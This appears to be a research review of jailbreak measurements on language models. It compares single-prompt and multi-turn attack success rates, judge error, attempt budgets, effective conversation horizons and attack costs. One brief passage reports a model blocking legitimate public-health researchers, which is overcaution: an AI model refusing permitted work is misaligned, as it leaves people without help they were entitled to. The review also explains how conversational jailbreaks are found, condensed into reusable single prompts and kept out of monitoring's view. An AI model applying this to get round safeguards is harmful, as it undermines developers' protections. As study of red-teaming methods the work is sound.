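Cisco's next study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 models with private parameters from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in May 2026. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, with an attacker that could adapt to the replies.

Across the 15 models, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The table shows seven of the models, including those with the lowest and highest rates for each type of attack.

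| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

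Models rank differently in conversation than on single prompts. GPT-5.4 looked far safer than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but failed three times as often as Nova 2 Lite in conversation. Failure rates differed by more than 15 points between the two formats for eight of the 15 models. Five of those rates were higher in conversation, and the three that were lower all belonged to Amazon models.

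Multiples can hide the size of an increase. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about five times as often in conversation and Gemini 3 Pro only four times as often, but Claude's failure rate rose by 9 percentage points and Gemini's by 55. Multiples are also sensitive to small errors when the single-prompt rate is low. If Cisco's judge raised false alarms as often as Timm and colleagues' did (2.3%), most of GPT-5.4's 2.74% single-prompt failure rate could be mistakes, and its "ninefold" increase would be unreliable.

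The closed models failed less often in conversation than the open-weight models had. Half of them failed on at most 16% of attacks, but Gemini and Grok raised the average considerably, to 27.5%. All five Claude models failed on between 11% and 16% of attacks, as did the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4.

Differences within that group are mostly too small to mean anything. Conley and Chang give each rate *p* a margin of error based on the number of attacks *n*:

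margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With about 466 attacks per model, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% has a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. Five other models had rates between 12.2% and 13.5%, so the test can't rank these six. The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula for the margin treats attacks as independent, and several attacks can belong to the same conversation.

The multi-turn rates are also percentages of attacks, not of conversations, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% rate could therefore mean that attacks succeeded in anywhere from about 11% of its conversations, if the successes were concentrated in the same conversations, to 54%, if no conversation contained more than one success.

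Grok 4.1 Fast has a setting that makes the model reason in writing before it answers. With the setting on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the rate for single prompts fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. This is the most convincing comparison in the study because Conley and Chang changed only the setting and kept the model and the tests the same. However, the comparison covers only one model, and they don't show why reasoning helped. A product's developer chooses the setting, so customers talking to a shop's chatbot would have no way of knowing whether it was on.

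**Strategies.** Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families. Across all 15 models, gradual escalation in the style of Crescendo worked least often, at 20%, and adopting a persona worked most often, at 30%. The choice of model mattered much more, with a gap of 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models within each attack family. The pattern was similar in the open-weight study, where all five strategies succeeded 89% to 95% of the time against Mistral Large 2 and 20% to 33% against Gemma.

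All 15 models date from May 2026 or earlier, and several of their developers have since released successors, so these figures describe that generation of models. Cisco adds newer models to a public leaderboard.

### What Cisco's design can't show

The biggest problem is that the single prompts and the conversations contained different requests. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they were known to work, and success depended heavily on the type of prompt. Prompts built on a kind of impersonation that Cisco calls "Imposter AI" succeeded 37.5% of the time, far more often than most other types. By subject, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice led the single-turn failures. In the conversations, the success rate was 61% for requests about murder and 4% for bomb threats, but each model faced only about five attacks on each subject. A different mix of requests in either set would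 have changed the gap between the single-turn and conversation results.

Amazon's Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova 2 Lite all failed far less often in conversation than on single prompts. If the requests were the same and the attackers equally good, attacks in conversation should succeed at least about as often, because an attacker can open with the best single prompt and stop if it works. So either the conversational tests used harder requests, or their attacker missed methods that worked in the single prompts. A similar difference in requests or attackers could have inflated the gap for Gemini or GPT-5.4.

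Conley and Chang also used the success labels in Cisco's data without judging the replies again, and they give no error rate for those labels. The earlier study warns that its AI judge may have produced both false alarms and misses.

Both studies tested models without the extra protection of a finished product, such as a filter that reads the whole conversation. Such a filter might have stopped many of the multi-turn attacks, or even more of the single prompts, so these results don't show whether adding filters would widen or narrow the gap.

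Cisco has a commercial interest in the answer. In its summary of the May study, Cisco argues that if no model is safe in conversation, protection has to come from outside the model, and names its own product, AI Defense. Its researchers used part of that product to test the open-weight models. Cisco also does business with at least one developer whose models it tests. Chang and Varakantam announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (November 2026) that the product would use one of Anthropic's models to attack others.

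A large gap between failure rates on single prompts and in conversations helps sell a product that monitors conversations. Conley and Chang nevertheless reported the Amazon results prominently, although those results weaken the simple version of that sales pitch. They also published enough detail for readers to see the problems with the comparison.

### Biological weapons in five turns

In July 2026, Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The researchers gradually steered each conversation around the model's restrictions.

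The headline also includes success rates of up to 88%. But the article's range of 8% to 88% matches the May study, which covered subjects from murder to brand names, so it isn't a success rate for biological weapons. The July test shows that five turns can be enough to get some information, but we can't tell from it how often they are enough, or how useful the information would be to someone trying to build a weapon.

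Blocking more of these conversations can also block legitimate work. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch from rodents.

### The same requests in both formats

A fairer test keeps the request the same and changes only the format. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), using an existing attack that swaps sensitive words for others with a cipher. The attack worked 21.0% of the time as a single prompt and 24.1% of the time as a conversation.

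Some individual models show much larger differences than that small average. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation, 8.3% worked only as a single prompt, and the other half worked both ways. Testing with single prompts alone would have missed the first group. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt.

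Those percentages may rest on very few cases, since five and one successes out of 12 would give 41.7% and 8.3%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the result fits Cisco's finding that some models are weaker on single prompts and others in conversation, and here a difference in the requests can't explain it.

*MultiBreak* contains a similar comparison on slightly newer models. Song, Liu and colleagues took 50 harmful requests unlike those already in their collection. They sent each one unchanged, then used models trained to write attacks to turn it into conversations of different lengths.

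| Target | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Conversational attacks succeeded more often than single prompts on all three models, but by much smaller margins than in Cisco's studies. The test should even have favoured conversations, because the single prompts were ordinary requests from an existing collection, while the conversations came from attackers trained on successful jailbreaks. Going beyond six turns made the attacks slightly more successful on two models and less successful on the third.

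The single-prompt rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 prompts. A rate of 8% means four successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The increase on Llama is therefore probably real, but the increase on DeepSeek could easily be chance.

The conversations were also written in advance, so the attacker couldn't respond to the model's replies. An attacker who could, like the ones in Cisco's conversations, might have gained more from the extra turns. However, the conversation generators had learned from attacks that succeeded against similar models.

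The same paper reports larger increases in categories where single prompts rarely worked. Switching to six turns raised the success rate there by as much as 44.8 points. But Song, Liu and colleagues chose those categories because their single-turn rates were the lowest, and some of those rates would probably have risen in any second test. They also built the collection from conversations that had succeeded against several models, so its success rates overstate how often a typical conversation works.

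The comparison is also uncertain because success rates depend on which model scores the attacks. On the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83% of the collection's attacks as successes, while GPT-4o-mini counted 27%. That 56-point difference is bigger than most of the gaps between single prompts and conversations.

The quality of an attack also affects how often it succeeds, whether it uses one turn or several. *OpenRT* (2026), which compared many attacks on the same models, found that two adaptive methods, X-Teaming and EvoSynth, worked on the widest range of targets. RedQueen, which fits harmful requests into ready-made conversations, generally did worse than the stronger attacks even though it uses several turns. GPTFuzzer, a single-turn attack that tries many variations of its prompt, succeeded 87% to 97% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.

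## Is it the conversation that matters, or the extra attempts and the judge?

A conversation gives the model a history to build on, but it also gives the attacker more attempts. Someone who asks the shop's chatbot for its discount code in ten separate chats has a better chance than someone who asks once, even though no message builds on another. The judge also has ten replies to score instead of one, and so more chances to wrongly report a leak. The difference in measured success between single prompts and conversations could therefore come from the context, the search budget (the turns, retries and restarts available to the attacker) or the scoring.

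### What extra attempts would do by themselves

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each attempt has a 1% chance, ten attempts succeed 9.6% of the time and 392 attempts 98% of the time.

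In Cisco's tests of closed models, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. With ten independent attempts, each with a 2.74% chance of success, at least one would succeed 24.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, and at least one of seven independent attempts at 18.10% would succeed 75.3% of the time. An attacker who learned nothing from the replies could therefore roughly match both increases in seven to ten messages.

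This illustration doesn't explain Cisco's results. Conley and Chang used different requests for the single prompts and the conversations, so no single value of *p* applies to both. The formula also can't explain the three Amazon models that failed less often in conversation, because extra attempts can only raise the chance of at least one success.

The same calculation casts doubt on a more direct comparison. *AutoAdv* (2025) introduces an automated attacker that succeeded 35% of the time with a single prompt and 86% of the time within five turns. The paper credits the improvement to gradual steering and to long conversations wearing down the model's defences. But five independent attempts at 35% would succeed 88% of the time, so the two rates don't show that the steering helped, though it may have.

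### Why the formula usually promises too much

Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose the shop's chatbot has 100 secrets, always reveals three of them and never reveals the rest. The share of secrets leaked is 3% after one attempt and still 3% after a thousand, whereas the formula predicts that nearly all of them will have leaked by then.

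Some of the researchers who built SEMA have worked out what happens between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary from request to request. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

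ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N<sup>−α</sup>,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests are close to impossible, so the success rate rises slowly.

In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average chance of success 9.1% per attempt. If every request had exactly that chance, ten attempts would succeed on 61% of requests. Because the chance varies between requests in the simulation, ten attempts succeed on only 41%.

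Zhou and Arel's tests of Crescendo on GPT-4 show the same shortfall with a real attack. One conversation succeeded 32% of the time, so the formula predicts a 98% chance that at least one of ten would succeed, but the actual figure was 71%.

The spread also affects which attack looks best. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, small random changes to the prompt worked less often on the first attempt than prompts from a trained attacker called ADV-LLM. By the fifteenth attempt, the random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM. A ranking based on one attempt can therefore be wrong for an attacker who makes twenty.

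Attempts within a conversation also affect one another. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that were refused in the first two of five turns. Attacks on the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B could recover, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. On a model like gpt-oss-20b, a clumsy early message can make later ones less likely to work, so ten messages in one conversation may be less effective than ten fresh chats, though they may be more effective if the early messages go well.

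### Many single prompts against one conversation

If extra attempts fully explained the advantage of conversational attacks, an attacker could do as well by repeating single prompts. On one old model, repeating the plain request works nearly as well as the best jailbreaks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's replies more random. On 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%.

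The two figures came from different judges, so the five-point difference means little. Many of the requests also weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten requests in the political category would clearly have broken OpenAI's rules if answered. Repetition may work less well on requests that a model has good reason to refuse.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found a comparison that gave one attack hundreds of times more attempts than the other. An earlier group had reported that changing the randomness settings of Llama 2 13B jailbroke it on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds a computed string of characters to the prompt. But the group had scored the best of 392 replies per request for the first method and only a single reply for GCG. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B models,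 the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. Most of the gain came from drawing many varied replies and counting the best.

But repeated single prompts don't work equally well everywhere. A study by He and colleagues compared single-turn and conversational methods on the same 159 HarmBench requests. The single-turn methods were not all limited to one attempt, since they included PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal.

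| Method | Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 64% | 23% | 11% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 35% | 30% | 41% |

On Qwen and Llama, the best method in the table is single-turn. On gpt-oss-20b, both single-turn methods nearly always failed, while the multi-turn ActorAttack reached 65 of the 159 goals. That looks like a real advantage for conversation on a model that resists direct requests.

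The scoring may explain part of it, since ActorAttack rarely succeeded against the same model in SEMA's tests. Crescendo's lead is based on fewer successes, as it reached 17 goals and AutoDAN-Turbo reached six.

### Fixing the budget and the judge

MT-JailBench, which breaks each attack into five interchangeable parts, was also built to test how much the budget and the judge matter. Zhang and colleagues ran five conversational attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 messages per goal. They then limited every method to ten messages in total, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

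They also scored the attacks in two ways. The first used each method's own judge, as its inventors would when reporting success rates. The second was stricter and counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and a judge that scores harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
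|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, the simplest method, moved from fourth place to first. It also ranked first on both Llama 3 models under the strictest conditions, while X-Teaming ranked first on GPT-5 with a success rate of 25.2%. Chain of Attack had appeared to break GPT-5 on 81.1% of goals, but its success rate was only 11.3% with ten messages and three judges.

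The budget mattered most for methods that start over when they fail. Averaged over the four target models, ActorBreaker's score fell by 29 points with the smaller budget, X-Teaming's by 23 and Chain of Attack's by 20. ActorBreaker could no longer change actors, and X-Teaming could no longer change plans. Foot-in-the-Door's score fell by 4 points, and Crescendo's average barely changed.

On GPT-4o, Crescendo scored five percentage points higher with fewer messages, a difference of eight goals out of 159. Having fewer messages shouldn't help, so the increase is probably chance, and it suggests how much two runs of the same attack can differ.

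Changing the judge had a larger effect overall. Requiring all three judges to agree lowered the rates by an average of 32 points across the five methods, while the smaller budget lowered them by 15. But two methods account for most of the judge's effect. Foot-in-the-Door fell 66 points and Chain of Attack fell 50, because their own judges were lenient. For the other three methods, changing the judge lowered the rates by 14 points on average, and the smaller budget lowered them by 17.

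Three judges who must all agree will reject some real successes, so the strict figures may be too low. But the same rule applied to every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the original one.

Running an attack more times can also make up for having fewer plans. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo and X-Teaming repeatedly, Crescendo, which uses a single plan, eventually did as well as X-Teaming, which uses many. Some of the success of an attack with an elaborate planner may therefore come from running it many times.

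These experiments compare conversational attacks only with each other. They show how strongly their success rate depends on the budget and the judge, but not how well a single-turn attack would have done with the same ten messages.

### How much of the history an attack needs

Another way to measure the value of context is to take a successful conversation and remove parts of it. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, cut messages from the start. They sent the remaining ones, unchanged and in order, in a new chat, and the target wrote new replies. If *v* is the score that the full attack reached at turn *j*, and ṽ<sub>k</sub> is the score when only the last *k* messages remain, then the effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that does about as well:

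H = min { k : ṽ<sub>k</sub> ≥ v − ε },

where ε is a small permitted loss. Dividing H by *j* gives the share of the messages that the attack still needs.

They tested successful X-Teaming and TROJail attacks of up to five turns. Attacks of three or more turns needed about 50% to 60% of their messages on average. In a larger test, 111 five-turn X-Teaming attacks needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone.

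Half may be too low, because each shortened version is another attempt on a model whose replies vary at random, and the researchers keep the shortest version that works. A lucky reply to one message therefore counts as proof that the earlier messages were unnecessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that repeated replays would give a more reliable estimate.

He and colleagues instead removed one exchange at a time from the conversation history and had the target answer the attacker's last message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the removed exchanges were critical, meaning that the attack failed without them. This method probably errs in the opposite direction, because a new reply can be harmless by chance even with the full history in place, and the missing exchange would then be wrongly counted as critical.

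Both studies therefore give a figure of roughly half, and they are biased in opposite directions. Context matters to many successful attacks, but much of a typical conversation is unnecessary once the attacker knows what to say.

The last question in the shop example might also work in a fresh chat, but the attacker needed the earlier replies to think of it. Wei, Lee and Erichson likewise warn that messages they could remove afterwards may still have been necessary for discovering the later ones.

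Keeping some of the conversation history even lowers the attacker's success rate. Wei, Lee and Erichson let X-Teaming attack six models for five turns, then gave each failed attack up to five more turns. Continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 points on average. Going back to the most promising turn, with all the messages that led there, raised it by 10.5. Going back to the same turn with only the messages needed to recover its score raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 20.1 points with the shortened history and 8.2 with the full one.

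Part of that gain could again come from extra attempts, since finding the shortest history requires sending several versions to the target and picking one that does well. But He and colleagues also found that some exchanges hurt the attack. In 5.9% of their tests on failed attacks, removing one exchange made the attack succeed.

### Giving credit to the right message

Both groups used these measurements to train better attackers, which further tests whether the measurements are meaningful. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit, so the attacker learns to repeat any unnecessary messages along with the useful ones.

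TRACE, a method by He and colleagues, gives more credit to messages whose removal made the final reply less harmful. When an attack fails, TRACE gives larger penalties to messages that were too harmful or too harmless for that stage of the conversation, or that strayed from the goal. Successful attacks usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later. Failed attacks often became too harmful too early or stayed harmless until the end. TRACE's success rate was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best existing attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

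Wei, Lee and Erichson changed only how TROJail distributes credit. They reduced the credit for messages before the effective horizon to between 10% and 30% of normal, choosing the best value for each target. The share of goals reached within three attempts rose by 6.9 points on average, and it rose in all nine combinations of target and test set. When they removed the early credit completely, performance improved in five combinations and got worse in four.

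That result supports the distinction between discovering an attack and repeating it. If the early messages did nothing, removing all the reward for them should have been harmless. They seem to matter less than the later messages, but an attacker that gets no reward for them can lose something useful.

### Conversations packed into one prompt

If the back-and-forth itself broke the model's safeguards, the attack should fail when all the attacker's messages are put into a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues tried this in *One-Shot is Enough* (2025), using the successful human conversations collected by Li and colleagues. They turned each conversation into single prompts containing the person's messages but none of the model's replies, and tested them on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

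The packed prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, in some cases beating the original conversations by up to 17.5 points. So on these models, an attack often needs what the person wrote but not the model's intermediate replies. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that Crescendo generally still worked when they pasted the whole conversation into one message.

The test doesn't show that single prompts are as good as conversations for finding an attack. Every conversation in the collection had already succeeded against some model, after a skilled person had spent up to half an hour learning what that model would accept. Ha and colleagues were therefore reusing attacks that people had found through conversation.

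Their combined score also favours the packed prompts because it is the highest score from three packed versions of each conversation, while the original gets only one attempt. If each version had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time.

A program can also learn a short attack. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to make another AI agent misuse its tools. With up to three turns, its success rate peaked at 77.4% on the hardest tasks. With one turn and a higher text limit, it peaked at 73.1%, using prompts of only about 70 tokens (roughly 50 words). Each format had only one training run, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. The attacker had also practised on its target during training, so it had less need to learn during the attack.

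An average can also make conversation look useful in general when most of the benefit comes from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on an AI agent that makes payments, once as single prompts and once as conversations. At the middle levels of difficulty, the six categories of attack produced ten forbidden transfers in about 36,600 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 34,900 conversational ones. One category accounted for 112 of the 130, up from one in the single-turn test. The other five together rose from nine to 18. This is a narrow setting with very low success rates, but any published average that isn't broken down by technique could hide a similar concentration.

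### How many successes survive a second look

The most thorough recent check on scoring is Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) in Turin. Franco attacked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. This is the study that found one-shot persuasion mostly ineffective against them.

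During each attack, a language model scored the replies and flagged apparent successes. Franco then sent every flagged reply to five other models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of the five classified it as harmful.

Together, the judges confirmed 3,217 of the 6,840 flagged replies (47%). Individually, OpenAI's model confirmed 66.5% and Google's only 20.0%. Because Google's judge confirmed so few, a reply usually needed the votes of all four others.

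The share of flagged replies that survived the second look also depended on the attack. It was 15.5% for the PAIR campaign against Opus 4.8 and 55.2% for one-shot persuasion against the same model. These shares imply that the original scorer had flagged about 49% of PAIR attacks and 5% of persuasion attacks, a ninefold difference. After the second look, the rates were 7.7% and 3.0%, a difference of about two and a half times. The PAIR campaign covered only some of the types of harm, but the resulting difference in requests can't explain why a much larger share of PAIR's flagged replies failed the check.

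A likely reason is that extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. PAIR could send up to 96 prompts for one request, and it stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success. It was therefore searching for replies that satisfied the scorer, whether or not they were harmful. The repeated-attempts formula applies to the judge's mistakes as well:

P(at least one false alarm in k replies) = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>,

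where *f* is the chance of a false alarm on one harmless reply. With the 2.3% rate that FAR.AI measured for its own judges, ten harmless replies would produce at least one false alarm 21% of the time. A model that never failed would then appear to fail in about a fifth of ten-turn conversations. Real false alarms also cluster, because a judge that misreads one reply will probably misread similar ones, so the true figure should be lower. It would still be higher for a conversation than for a single prompt if the judge scored every reply.

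Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both sides. In their example, two models each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The same could happen when comparing single prompts with conversations, and researchers rarely report their judge's errors separately for the two.

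Franco also varied how many judges had to vote that a model had failed. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, Opus 4.8's failure rate was 10.4% when one vote was enough, 5.8% when four were required and 1.4% when the judges had to be unanimous. Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate at every setting. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and better when three or more were required.

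Judges can miss real failures too. Franco read a sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful, and about a fifth began by refusing or warning the user, then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that looked only at the opening would have marked them as safe. Nobody has checked the results by hand on a large scale. The panel also judged only replies that the first scorer had flagged, so it couldn't recover any that the scorer had missed.

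The confirmed results also include a search without conversation. Franco used TAP, a relative of PAIR that tries several rewritten prompts at each step and develops the most promising ones. TAP broke Fable 5 on 5.0% of requests, compared with 0.4% for persuasion without feedback. The rates were 8.5% and 3.0% on Opus 4.8, and 8.8% and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. On one of the three models, Fable 5, retries and feedback alone produced a twelvefold increase, larger than the ninefold increase Cisco reported for GPT-5.4 in conversation.

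### How the gap divides up

No study has varied the context, the budget and the scoring together on the same requests, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap each one explains. The best estimate for context alone comes from tests that sent the same requests both as single prompts and as conversations written in advance, with no retries. The average gaps in those tests were about 3 to 13 points, mostly on small or old models. *MultiBreak*, the source of the higher figure, also found that the advantage of conversation grew with the number of turns when it counted only the first attempt, which is evidence that the advantage comes from context rather than extra runs.

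The budget can add more than that. In MT-JailBench it added between 0 and 29 points, depending on the method, and an attacker can use the same budget on single prompts. If part of the gap between conversational and single-turn attacks disappears when single-turn attacks get equal retries, that part is not evidence that conversation itself is dangerous.

Scoring can change a published success rate more than any other factor, by up to 66 points for one method. Its effect on the gap between conversational and single-turn attacks is harder to estimate. If half the successes a judge counts in each format are false, both rates double and their ratio stays the same. That ratio grows only if the judge makes more mistakes on conversations, which the PAIR campaign suggests can happen when an attacker keeps trying until a scorer records a success.

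For GPT-5.4, either ten attempts or a modest rate of false alarms could account for most of the increase Cisco reported. Gemini 3 Pro's rise to 73% is too large for a few false alarms to explain, and extra attempts would explain it only if nearly all the requests were about equally easy. So context or a better attacker probably contributed to that rise. The evidence for context is even stronger on gpt-oss-20b, where repeated single prompts nearly always failed.

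Much of the benefit of a conversation seems to come from what the attacker learns rather than from its effect on the model. The attacker learns from the replies which question will work, and after that a shorter conversation, or even a single prompt, is often enough. A developer who tests a model only with fixed single prompts will miss attacks that take a conversation to find, including some that anyone could later send as one message.

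## What does it cost to find a failure?

An attack that took an evening of conversation to find may take seconds to use again. The total effort therefore depends on how hard the attack was to find and how often the attacker reuses it. Someone also has to check whether the reply contains what the attacker wanted. Anyone can check the shop's discount code by trying it at the till, but checking the instructions for a chemical reaction takes a chemist.

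Write *F* for the cost of the search, *m* for the cost of one use and *n* for the number of requests. The average cost per request is

(F + n·m) / n = F/n + m.

If a tester spends $60 finding wording that makes the shop's chatbot reveal anything in its instructions, and each use costs one cent, a single request costs $60.01, but a thousand requests cost an average of seven cents each. If the attack works on only some requests, the cost per success is the average cost per request divided by the share that succeed.

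A conversation tailored to one request doesn't get cheaper with use. The questions about mistyped codes that led to the discount code won't reveal the staff rota, so the tester has to hold a new conversation and pay for all of it. If each conversation costs *C*, and *C* is more than *m*, the reusable attack becomes cheaper once

n > F / (C − m).

### Why a conversation uses so much text

Companies that sell access to a model through an API charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. They charge for what the model reads as well as for what it writes. At each turn, the model reads the whole conversation so far. If each message has *a* tokens and each reply has *b*, then over *T* turns the target reads

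a × T(T + 1)/2 + b × T(T − 1)/2 tokens.

If the target model reprocesses the whole conversation at each turn, an eight-turn attack with 100 tokens in each message and 500 in each reply uses 17,600 input tokens (3,600 from messages and 14,000 from replies). A single-turn attack with a 100-token prompt uses 100. Sixteen turns would use 73,600, over four times as many as eight, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

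The cost grows more slowly than the number of tokens read, because the provider also charges for the replies in both formats. If the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the single prompt and its reply cost 1.3 cents and the eight-turn conversation costs 18.8 cents, about 14 times as much. Many providers also discount text they have stored from earlier turns. A 90% discount would lower the conversation's cost to about 11 cents, less than nine times that of the single prompt.

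An automated search costs more than this because the attacker model also has to read the replies and a judge has to score them. Failed conversations also cost money, so if one conversation in four succeeds, each success costs as much as four conversations.

A tester's time usually costs far more than the tokens. The human testers in Li and colleagues' study took 13 to 17 minutes per successful attack. At $60 an hour, 15 minutes costs $15, about 80 times the price of the tokens in the example. The $60 reusable attack would therefore be cheaper than human conversations by the fourth request. It would take about 340 requests to become cheaper than automated conversations that always succeeded at 18.8 cents each.

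### What poetry changes

Rewriting a request as a poem removes most of the work of searching for a jailbreak. In the Italian experiments, a language model rewrote each request in one pass, and the researchers sent each poem to the target model once. Each new request needs its own poem, but writing it doesn't involve the target model.

This suits testers, who can convert a set of prompts automatically and use it on every model they want to compare. Bisconti and colleagues converted 1,200 prompts into poems and sent each poem to 25 models, for a total of 30,000 attempts. At the 43% average success rate they measured, a tester would need about 2.3 poems to find each failure, compared with 12 of the original prose prompts. The method is much less productive on the most resistant models. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 0.6% of the poems, or one in 167, a rate so low that many of the recorded failures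 could be mistakes by the judges.

A poem that works the first time helps an attacker avoid detection, which a tester doesn't need to do. It leaves only one message, whereas a conversational search can leave a series of refused messages for the developer's monitoring to pick up. But an attacker usually wants the answer to a particular question. If the model refuses the poem that asks it, the attacker isn't helped by the model's failures on other people's questions, and learns nothing from the refusal if they stay with the one-pass method.

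### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, gives a dollar cost for finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques. Twenty-three are ways to frame the harmful request, 21 are additions such as a persona, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and six are scripted follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The researchers usually rewrote them, because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks.

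The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

They tested these on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. In half the goals, the harmful purpose is explicit. The other half, a set called DeepHarm, are technical questions with no stated purpose, chosen because hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to ask them. Outside specialists reviewed these questions.

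Trying all 1,500 combinations on every goal with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers filtered them in three stages. They made each decision separately for each model and area:

1. A combination had to work on at least four of eight goals.
2. The survivors had to work on at least half of 24 different goals.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

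The first stage took 240,000 attempts for the four models. It probably eliminated few good attacks, since an attack with a 75% chance of success on each goal would fail this stage only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Random combinations that worked | Expert-built combinations that worked | Cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
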